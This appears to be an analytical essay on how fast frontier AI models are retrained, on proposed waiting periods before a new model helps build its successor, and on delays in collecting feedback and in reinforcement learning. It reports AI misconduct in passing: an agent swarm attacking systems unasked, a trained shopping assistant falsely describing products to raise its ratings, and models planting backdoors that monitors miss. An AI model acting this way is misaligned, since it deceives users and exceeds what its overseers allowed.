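Equal losses suggest a shared base model, though they don't prove it. If the inference is right, o1 and probably o3 had the same base as GPT-4o, and three Sonnet models over eight months shared one base. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is evidence against the view that major advances need a full retrain. OpenAI taught o1 to reason at length before answering, and it scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base, scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

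Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all its progress came from post-training, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

Base models began to matter more again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may explain the shape of the curve, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on. But Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that the acceleration is only an artefact of measurement.

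Better base models have also been arriving faster than one would expect if developers trained each from scratch, one at a time. Fable 5 came out in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in the autumn, each with a lower loss than the one before. Anthropic may have had several pretraining runs going at once. Nesov suspects the simpler explanation that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining existing base models, and that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more pretraining.

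Mowshowitz dates the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3, but according to the software vendor's blog, GPT-5.5 was the first full retrain since GPT-4.5. Both can be right if OpenAI made GPT-5.3 through continued pretraining of an older base model.

If Nesov is right, developers have an option between a post-training update and a full retrain, which considerably weakens the case for three-month gaps. A developer could add a few weeks of pretraining, release the result and carry on training. Davidson's spreadsheet already assumes something like this, because each day's training adds to what the AI has already learned. Ege Erdil has built a version of the spreadsheet in which every new model starts from scratch. Other things being equal, that must be slower, since each restart discards the earlier training. Developers may still have to start from scratch when they want a larger model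 or a different architecture, and some of the largest advances may depend on doing so.

### Is the delay too small or too large?

Some critics would find even Davidson's slower results too fast, because they doubt that AI can speed up research so much. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls it very unlikely that AI research will become up to 100 times faster within a few years, even counting the time to train models, as Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast in *AI 2027*. The essay argues that automated researchers would be good at narrow targets such as lowering the loss, but that research depends more on looking through data, building intuitions and risking a large training run on a hunch. It also expects each further gain to cost more, and considers progress too dependent on growing compute to be self-reinforcing.

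A reader who thinks a fast explosion is likely replied that the large speed-ups in *AI 2027* come only after AI has surpassed people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The forecast is that research would then run about 25 times as fast. Neither side says much about the length of training runs, which would matter a lot at that speed. If a training run still took three months, more than six years' worth of research at the old pace would accumulate during a single run.

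Developments since the essay was written, around the time of o3, count against parts of it. It described traditional pretraining as saturating, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen at several times the earlier rate. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and larger training runs are a poor explanation for the records set by models below 10²⁶ operations. The essay's doubts about a runaway speed-up have held up better. According to Radar Digital, improvement in capability scores has accelerated much less than improvement in pretraining loss, so faster progress in the base model doesn't automatically make the finished model's capabilities improve equally fast.

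The objection that the delay is overestimated now seems the stronger one, at least for the near future. Reinforcement learning has produced major advances on old base models, and continued pretraining may be improving the base models themselves without training from scratch. Kaplan expects that if the industry limited pretraining, developers would turn to smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which implies that reinforcement learning can partly replace pretraining. Full retraining probably still determines how quickly the very largest models advance, but developers can make a great deal of progress while waiting for it.

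Although Interconnects has doubts about an explosion, it also expects developers to learn how to keep training a model while people are using it. It foresees a control problem, because a model that changes during use leaves no time for the usual safety training.

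## The view that a minimum wait should be imposed

If neither training nor testing will reliably keep new models weeks apart, the people who oversee AI can count on that time only if a rule guarantees it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule in November 2026. Under his proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it for research on its successors for 60 to 90 days after training.

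In September, Amodei made his case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

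Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little harm, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet.

He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't do much as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, which left researchers little to study. Today's models do both, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

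### What would have to wait

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for a US law on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The fourth, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, includes the waiting period. Amodei doesn't object to AI companies using models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which they have done for years. But he thinks it would be dangerous to let a model build its successor, and that successor build the next one, without any person understanding the process. AI can't do this yet, but he expects it may be able to soon.

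He uses the wait to set a limit between these extremes. It would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could make it much longer than 90 days.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that safety and security staff can use the model from the start. Amodei says the period may grow. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

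The waiting period doesn't delay a model's release. Anthropic could sell a model on the day it finished training but would still have to wait two weeks before using it for this kind of research. The company has announced other delays, which Constantin (2026) describes separately in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| Measure | What it holds up | How long |
|---|---|---|
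| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's waiting period | The same use, for each model that advances the frontier | 14 days |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of pretraining for its next generation | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its software for detecting misuse improves |

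Amodei says no safety incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company wants to use the time to protect the next model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

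A minimum wait lengthens the retraining cycle by less if other necessary work happens during the wait. If Anthropic would spend ten days testing a new model anyway before letting researchers use it, a 14-day wait that includes the testing adds only four days. The wait also doesn't have to reduce the number of new models, because several can be waiting at once, just as retraining cycles can overlap.

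### Why a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only four months

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock estimated the proposal's effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't give the extra year or two he hopes for.

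The wait delays research only briefly, because the company continues it with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that better models make research 1% faster every day. A company that has to use a 14-day-old model then works about 14% more slowly than it otherwise would, so it loses about a seventh of a day every day. At 1% a day, the pace of research doubles in 69 days, and over that time the losses add up to about ten days. In general, if the wait is *W* days and research becomes *S* times as fast between now and superintelligence, the total delay is about

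*W* ln *S*,

as long as *W* is short. It doesn't matter how quickly the speed-up happens. In a faster explosion, a two-week-old model is further behind, but the company has to put up with that for less time. The formula gives Gould and Bostock's 37 days if research becomes about 14 times as fast.

For a 60-day wait, the same speed-up would give a delay of 159 days, more than the 126 they found. The formula overstates the effect of long waits because a long wait slows progress, so a 60-day-old model isn't as far behind. Each extra day of waiting therefore adds a little less delay than the one before. By their figures, a day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days under the 14-day rule and by 2.1 days under the 60-day rule.

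Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports similar estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. The delay is longer for white-collar work because that milestone comes later, so the wait slows more of the acceleration leading up to it.

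Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company improves its model in many small steps, no single step may be significant, and researchers could use each new version immediately. Continued pretraining and frequent post-training updates make small steps easy. An agency could close this gap by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait, so small gains would eventually add up to a significant one.

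Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers keep working during the delay and can still improve existing base models with reinforcement learning. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for post-training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose the pretence. Even if the delay hardly slows progress, it can still serve Anthropic's stated purpose of securing the weights before it has a more dangerous model to protect.

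### Critics who want a much longer delay

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Anthropic's promise "lame" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. Even then, he points out, humanity gains only 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half that, because their model assumes research continues during the wait.

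Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and he wants the car to stop. He also objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

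RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic stops and the competitor carries on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. This argument assumes that Anthropic is the safer developer and that its withdrawal would not persuade anyone else to stop. Häggström rejects the second assumption. He belongs to a camp that wants companies to stop unilaterally to raise awareness, and the public reaction might then slow the competitor too.

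The same argument is weaker against a longer wait than against a complete stop. By Gould and Bostock's figures, lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 would set Anthropic back about three months by the time of superintelligence. US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose the lead but would remain close enough to influence the others.

Lifland supports waiting periods and thinks Anthropic's experiment is good practice, but he wants a longer wait and other measures. He doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. His first choice is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He also favours limits on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, which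 would slow the work directly, whichever model was doing it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, shows the scale of what he has in mind. Its recommended plan is for humanity to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public.

### Critics who want the model to be public during the wait

Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would start it only when a model is released to the public. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that companies should not be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. A company could take as long as it liked to make the model safe for release.

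Patel worries that without a minimum wait, the leading companies will stop releasing their best models. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, user interfaces and legal questions, and on skills such as slide design that are of little use in AI research. A company racing towards superintelligence has good reason to skip that work. As progress speeds up, the same number of months between internal and public models will also mean a larger difference in ability. If the public could use each model first, he argues, people outside the company would see what was coming, developers would learn about alignment from real use, and one company would find it harder to gather power in secret.

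He argues that if the best models are too dangerous to release, they must be far too dangerous to build their successors. He compares withholding a model from the public while using it for that work to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. He says the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor.

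That argument is convincing for monitoring. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they probably can't catch it planting a backdoor in the next model either. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals. Anthropic's researchers aren't trying to trick Claude into designing a weapon, but some members of the public would try. A well-behaved model that strangers can easily manipulate might therefore be safer inside the company than outside.

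Anthropic's policy is nearly the reverse of Patel's. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models but can use them for research after 14 days. Under Patel's rule, the pause would also stop the research use, because the 90-day wait starts only when a model is released. Even with releases at their usual pace, the rule would force Anthropic to use noticeably older models. If a new Opus came out every 60 days, the newest one available for research would always have been public for between 90 and 150 days.

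Jacob Brinton had made a similar proposal on 24 November, six days before Amodei's second essay. *If it's not safe for the public* argues that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their internal research. Using data from METR's report on Anthropic, Brinton calculates that between late February and late September 2026, the company's best internal model was about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index. If this is the index Kaplan published, the difference is about as large as the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

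Brinton's rule sets no minimum wait. A company could release a model in the morning and use it to develop its successor that afternoon, so the rule might speed up releases more than it slows down research. He accepts that the rule wouldn't be enough alone to control the pace. It appeals to him because it would let outsiders see how capable the models are, while AI companies kept their revenue and the United States kept its lead over China.

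### What a wait might cost

The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

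Chinese developers might not be able to overtake American ones during a mandatory wait, since some of their progress comes from imitating American models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants tighter controls on chip exports. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, although he considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate.

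Lifland starts from the same limited lead but concludes that the United States has to reach an agreement with China. If safety needs years and the lead is only months, no American rule can provide enough time by itself. A short domestic wait is compatible with an international agreement, and Amodei has also called for coordination with China. But Amodei, unlike Lifland, seems to think that slowing down at home would achieve most of what is needed.

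A wait would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For patients in that position, a four-month delay could be fatal. Amodei accepts the delay because he thinks an accident with powerful AI could do far more damage.

Others oppose any slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's September essay, and Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. The article predates Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and so would do little to keep small competitors out. The concern about transparency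 is harder to dismiss, because Patel fears a model that only its developer can work on.

### Waits that governments already impose

Governments have so far delayed the release of models and left companies free to use them internally. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

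Lawfare's examples show how much pressure the government can put on developers under a voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers had no access to them for 19 days, until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A 30-day window for the government can make users wait longer for a better model, but it needn't slow research, because the company can use the model to help develop its successor during those 30 days. Amodei's waiting period delays that research but not the release. If a company observed both, they could run at the same time, and a 60-day research wait would end a month after the government's window.

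A company that made a small update to its model every five hours, as Cursor has done, could produce 144 versions in a 30-day window. Such frequent updates could continue only if the framework exempted them or the government reviewed many at once. Companies outside the framework may find it hard to learn which applies, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

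European law sets deadlines for paperwork but no minimum time between training and release. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", but doesn't have to wait for a reply before releasing it. The law presumes that a model meets the threshold if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers submit a safety report by the time of release, though in some cases they can submit the full report up to 15 business days later.

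Small updates are treated more lightly because the Commission's 2025 guidelines count further training by the same developer as part of the original model's life. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission of a new model after an update, but must keep the documentation current.

State laws don't require a wait either. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident but sets no minimum time before an update. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer can publish both on the same day, and a minor update needs no new report.

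California's definition of a frontier model may also leave out some very capable ones. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If lawmakers based a waiting period on the same threshold, it wouldn't apply to many of the models Amodei wants to slow down.

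## Data collection: how long before use yields a training signal

Even where no rule imposes a wait, a developer that wants to learn from real use has to wait until it knows how the model's work turned out. The minimum is easy to calculate. Let *D* be the delay between a piece of work and the moment the developer learns its outcome, *n* the number of outcomes the developer needs for training, and *r* the number per day that users will eventually supply. The model needs *n*/*r* days to do enough work, and the outcome of the last piece arrives *D* days later, so data collection takes at least

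*D* + *n*/*r*.

Doubling the number of users halves the time needed to collect enough results, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each result. If a person needs three weeks to find out whether a diet works, they will still need three weeks when a million other people are trying it.

The rate *r* is usually far lower than the rate of use, because most users never reveal how the work turned out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, gathered 151,837 pieces of work that a coding agent had done for real users. They could work out how much of the agent's code survived into the final version of the program for only 4% of these pieces. At that rate, a developer needs 25 pieces of work for each outcome.

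A developer can start training before all the outcomes are in, but some of its labels will be wrong. Advertisers have long had this problem. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) gives the example of a company that counts a sale if it comes within seven days of a click. If the company trains on the last 30 days of clicks, some of the "no sale" labels from the final week will be wrong. If buyers take two days on average and their delays follow an exponential distribution, a company that waits only one day after each click will miss 61% of its eventual sales.

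Even if cycles overlap, each training signal arrives at least *D* days after the use that produced it. With a three-week delay and daily updates, the newest outcomes always come from a model 21 versions old, so on-policy training is impossible.

### Edits, agent tasks and advice

The table shows how long it takes to collect 100,000 outcomes for three kinds of work. The arrival rates are invented, and the large developer gets 100 times as many outcomes per day as the small one.

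| Work | Delay | Small developer: outcomes per day | Small developer: total time | Large developer: outcomes per day | Large developer: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edit | 1 hour | 240,000 | 11 hours | 24 million | 1.1 hours |
| Agent task | 1 day | 10,000 | 11 days | 1 million | 1.1 days |
| Advice | 21 days | 1,000 | 121 days | 100,000 | 22 days |

In all three cases, the small developer spends most of its time gathering enough examples, so more users would speed it up a great deal. The large developer spends most of its time waiting for outcomes, and even infinitely many users would save it only six minutes on code edits and one day on advice.

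If Cursor's agents start working overnight and users check the results in the morning, the wait for feedback alone will be longer than the company's current five-hour loop.

Software with a hidden fault belongs in the same group as advice, because a security hole may not show for weeks. In a UK AI Security Institute trial described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. The advice lowered people's well-being at first, but two to three weeks later the researchers found no difference from the control group. A developer that used only the first measurement would have trained its model to avoid a harm that soon disappeared. About 95% of the participants, recruited through a research platform,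 completed the second survey. Ordinary chatbot users are much less likely to report back, which also lowers *r*.

### Simulated outcomes and simulated users

Immediate reactions can also be too favourable. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model as a shopping assistant, with a larger model playing the customers. The assistant could see product details that the customers couldn't. When it was rewarded for ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose, but customers ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one case the assistant falsely claimed that products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted.

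Liang and colleagues then had an AI simulate what happened after the purchase and showed the result to the rater before asking for a rating. The assistant's sales talk couldn't change the simulated outcome, so misleading customers no longer raised its ratings. Customers' real benefit rose during training, and a study with human participants confirmed the improvement. The simulation takes seconds of computing instead of weeks of waiting. But this case was easy to simulate because a table of product features contained the right answer. To simulate the result of a diet or a career change, the AI would have to guess, and the model would be trained on its wrong guesses.

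Developers also simulate the users themselves, which cuts the delay to almost nothing and makes *r* as large as their computing power allows. But this introduces a bias that a larger sample can't remove. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this bias by having 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then having 31 AI models play the same customers with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were too polite, gave all their details at once and rarely complained about mistakes. People kept 29% of their messages short, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

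The size of the error depends on which model simulates the user and which people it simulates. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and the simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

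*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a biased simulator could still be good enough for training. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and showed the results to 283 people. When an ordinary model had played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, so the training had no measurable benefit. The figure was 58% when the simulator had first learned from real conversations. A larger simulator gave better results only if it had learned from real users.

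Good simulation therefore seems to require real data, though real data doesn't guarantee it. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour. All four resembled real customers less than the best general-purpose models did, probably because they were bad at following the detailed instructions for each role. A simulator trained on data from last year's users may also poorly predict how people will react to something only the new model can do.

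Predicting which of two versions users will prefer is harder still, because the differences are often small. Hut and Masoero's *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) replayed 67 past marketing tests at Amazon with 1,000 simulated customers each. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests. Always guessing that the new version was better would have been right in 57%, and even a repeat of the real test would agree with the original only 69% of the time. Because the simulated customers also tended to favour new versions, Hut and Masoero don't consider the 70% clear evidence that the simulation can tell good changes from bad ones. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the size of the effects. Correcting its estimates with data on customers' earlier behaviour cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 in the 16 tests where they tried this.

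By contrast, *SimGym* (2026) reports that simulated shoppers modelled on a shop's real customers can reliably predict the results of such tests. Its shoppers browse two versions of a whole online shop, and changes on that scale may have larger effects than a new banner.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that, for long-term outcomes, a developer has to rely on the simulated click matching the real click and on the real click indicating a good result months later. If each of these predictions is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the combination is right only 68% of the time.

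### AI graders

An AI grader predicts the eventual outcome of real work from a record of it, so the developer doesn't have to wait for that outcome. Wang and colleagues trained one on their coding data. Because so few pieces of work had a known outcome, they also trained the grader to recognise 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. It ranked work whose code had survived intact above work whose code hadn't in 69% of pairs. A grader trained only on benchmark tasks did so in 45% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

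They also checked whether the grader's choices made good training data. The original model solved 233 of 500 benchmark tasks. It solved 239 after training on work the grader had picked, and 252 after training on work whose code had survived. Training on the grader's picks produced about a third of the gain from training on real outcomes, and six extra tasks could easily be luck.

Graders can be useful even when they are often wrong. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had an AI predict whether a coding attempt would pass its tests before the attempt was finished. Its ranking of two attempts agreed with the test results only 60–65% of the time. A model trained on these predictions still solved 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on finished attempts, and training used 52.7% fewer tokens. Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a model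 can learn to exploit consistent ones. The grading criteria came from earlier attempts with known results, so the developer still had to wait for those results once.

A small number of real outcomes can correct a grader's consistent errors. In Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), trusted labels for 5% of the examples were enough to rank pairs of AI systems correctly 99% of the time. Without the correction, the true value never fell within the margins of error around the grader's scores. This method divides the bound's *n* by 20 but doesn't change *D*, because trusted labels for an outcome that takes three weeks still take three weeks. A developer can avoid the wait by reusing an old correction, as long as the new model's outputs don't lead the grader to make new kinds of errors.

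### Tasks that check themselves

A program can run a test or check a mathematical proof in seconds or minutes without any users. This is the main reason reinforcement learning has concentrated on code and mathematics. A proof checker makes almost no mistakes, although people can give it a statement that isn't quite what they meant. Software tests are less reliable.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standards than by the automatic tests. Some of the models' changes were badly written, while others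 broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's models may do better.

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, other tests are too strict because a programmer wrote them to check one particular solution. In the customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, the automatic check compares the final state of a database with the expected one. The people playing customers judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be partly successful at best.

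### Data that people have to make

When neither users nor machines can supply the right data, developers pay experts to write examples or build training environments, simulated workplaces where a model can practise and be scored. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

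The time this takes depends mostly on how many suitable experts there are. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 new tasks, and each takes one expert 20 hours to build and another 5 hours to check. Fifty experts working 40 hours a week would need twelve and a half weeks. Five hundred could finish in nine days, if the developer could find that many. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that there are only so many top red-teamers to hire, and that people who rush the work will "just produce slop" (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*). Checking is also slow because tasks may need more than one reviewer. If experienced maintainers reject a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, one person's opinion isn't enough to settle whether a task is good.

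Developers can keep much of this work from delaying retraining by ordering environments months before they need them. They can't do this for a weakness that only appears once the model is in use.

### Whether data could stop an intelligence explosion

In its essay, Forethought asks whether the need for data could prevent the software intelligence explosion that Davidson modelled, in which AI takes over AI research. It concludes that data would slow the explosion but not stop it, and that it would be surprising if the explosion took more than twice as long.

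The essay first argues that better software gets the same ability out of less data, so progress in software doesn't depend on an ever larger supply. It accepts that progress would become harder in two ways. Once AI is better than the best experts, they can no longer supply better examples for it to learn from. And when AI invents a new technique, there won't be millions of human-written posts and programs that explain it. But Forethought expects these difficulties to lengthen every step by a similar proportion. If each step took 50% longer, steps that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate.

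After the explosion, AI would have to learn all the other jobs in the economy. Forethought expects that by then it will learn from as few examples as a person does. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each to learn from. Firms might refuse to share such data with an AI company that could then serve their competitors. Forethought responds that the company could train a separate model for each firm, and that firms would find it hard to hold out once a competitor had agreed to share.

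Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that AI will need data before it can master AI research. Much of what researchers and engineers know has never been written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he thinks it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects many such obstacles to add several years to the process.

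The feedback delay strengthens Reed's case because it adds a fixed time to each step. If we add a two-month wait for outcomes to each step in the example above, the steps take 14, 8, 5 and 3.5 months, and no later step can take less than two. Progress would accelerate for a while and then continue at a steady pace. More efficient learning reduces *n*, and money can increase *r*, but neither reduces *D*.

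How much this matters depends on which outcomes AI researchers have to wait for. Forethought points out that AI companies can observe AI research directly, since it happens on their own computers, and a small experiment can give a result within hours. It may take months to learn whether a whole line of research was worth pursuing, and Reed counts this kind of judgement among the skills that AI would have to learn from experience. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research if what models learn in one environment doesn't carry over well to others. The two positions are therefore partly compatible, since a lack of data could delay the start of an explosion for years but do little to slow it once it was under way.

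## Reinforcement learning: why more chips do not always shorten a run

Once a developer has tasks and a way to score the model's attempts at them, it can start reinforcement learning. A run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, which have to happen in order. More chips shorten each step, but a step can't be shorter than the model's slowest attempt at a task. Once steps are that short, doubling the computing power would not make the run finish sooner.

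### What happens in one training step

*ROSE* (2026) describes the usual method for training agents. Each training step starts with a batch of tasks, and the model attempts each one several times from the same starting point. If the task is to repair a program, the model reads code, edits a file, sees the result and continues until it is done. A separate program then scores the attempt.

The training software compares the model's attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose the model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts, with 1 point for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The software changes the weights to make the successful behaviour more likely, then sends the new weights to the chips that generate the next batch. If all 16 attempts succeed,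 or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

The next batch should come from the improved model, so it can't start until the weights have changed. The model might learn a lot from many attempts generated in parallel, but it can't use any of that until the next batch.

### The slowest attempt sets the pace

Let *S* be the number of steps, *L* the duration of the longest attempt in a batch, *W* the chip-hours needed to generate the whole batch, and *C* the number of chips. The run takes about

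*S* × max(*L*, *W*/*C*).

Scoring the attempts and changing the weights add a little time to each step. More chips reduce *W*/*C* but don't reduce *L*, because a model writes its tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it.

If a run has 1,000 steps and the model writes each 64,000-token attempt at 100 tokens a second, each attempt takes 640 seconds and the run takes at least 7.4 days. If each batch has 1,000 attempts and each chip can generate ten attempts at once at that speed, the run takes 14.8 days with 50 chips and 7.4 days with either 100 or 1,000 chips.

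A speed of 100 tokens a second is slightly high for the largest models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists the speeds customers get as 66 tokens a second for Astra and 69 for Fable. At 66 tokens a second, the same run would take 11.2 days.

Agents that work for hours on a task are much slower to train. If each attempt lasts eight hours and each training step waits for the previous one to finish, 500 steps take 4,000 hours, or about 167 days. Developers want to train on such tasks, as Cursor did for Grok 4.7.

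*ROSE* finds that a few attempts take far longer than the rest, which can make extra chips counterproductive. Suppose attempt lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of one hour. The slowest of 100 attempts then takes 5.2 hours on average, and the slowest of 1,000 takes 7.5. A developer that used its new chips to run a batch ten times as large would make the average step about 44% longer.

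### Why larger batches stop reducing the number of steps

A larger batch might still reduce the number of steps a run needs, because averaging over more attempts gives a less noisy estimate of how the weights should change. But even a perfect estimate applies only to the current weights. After a small update, the model has to make new attempts before the next update can be estimated.

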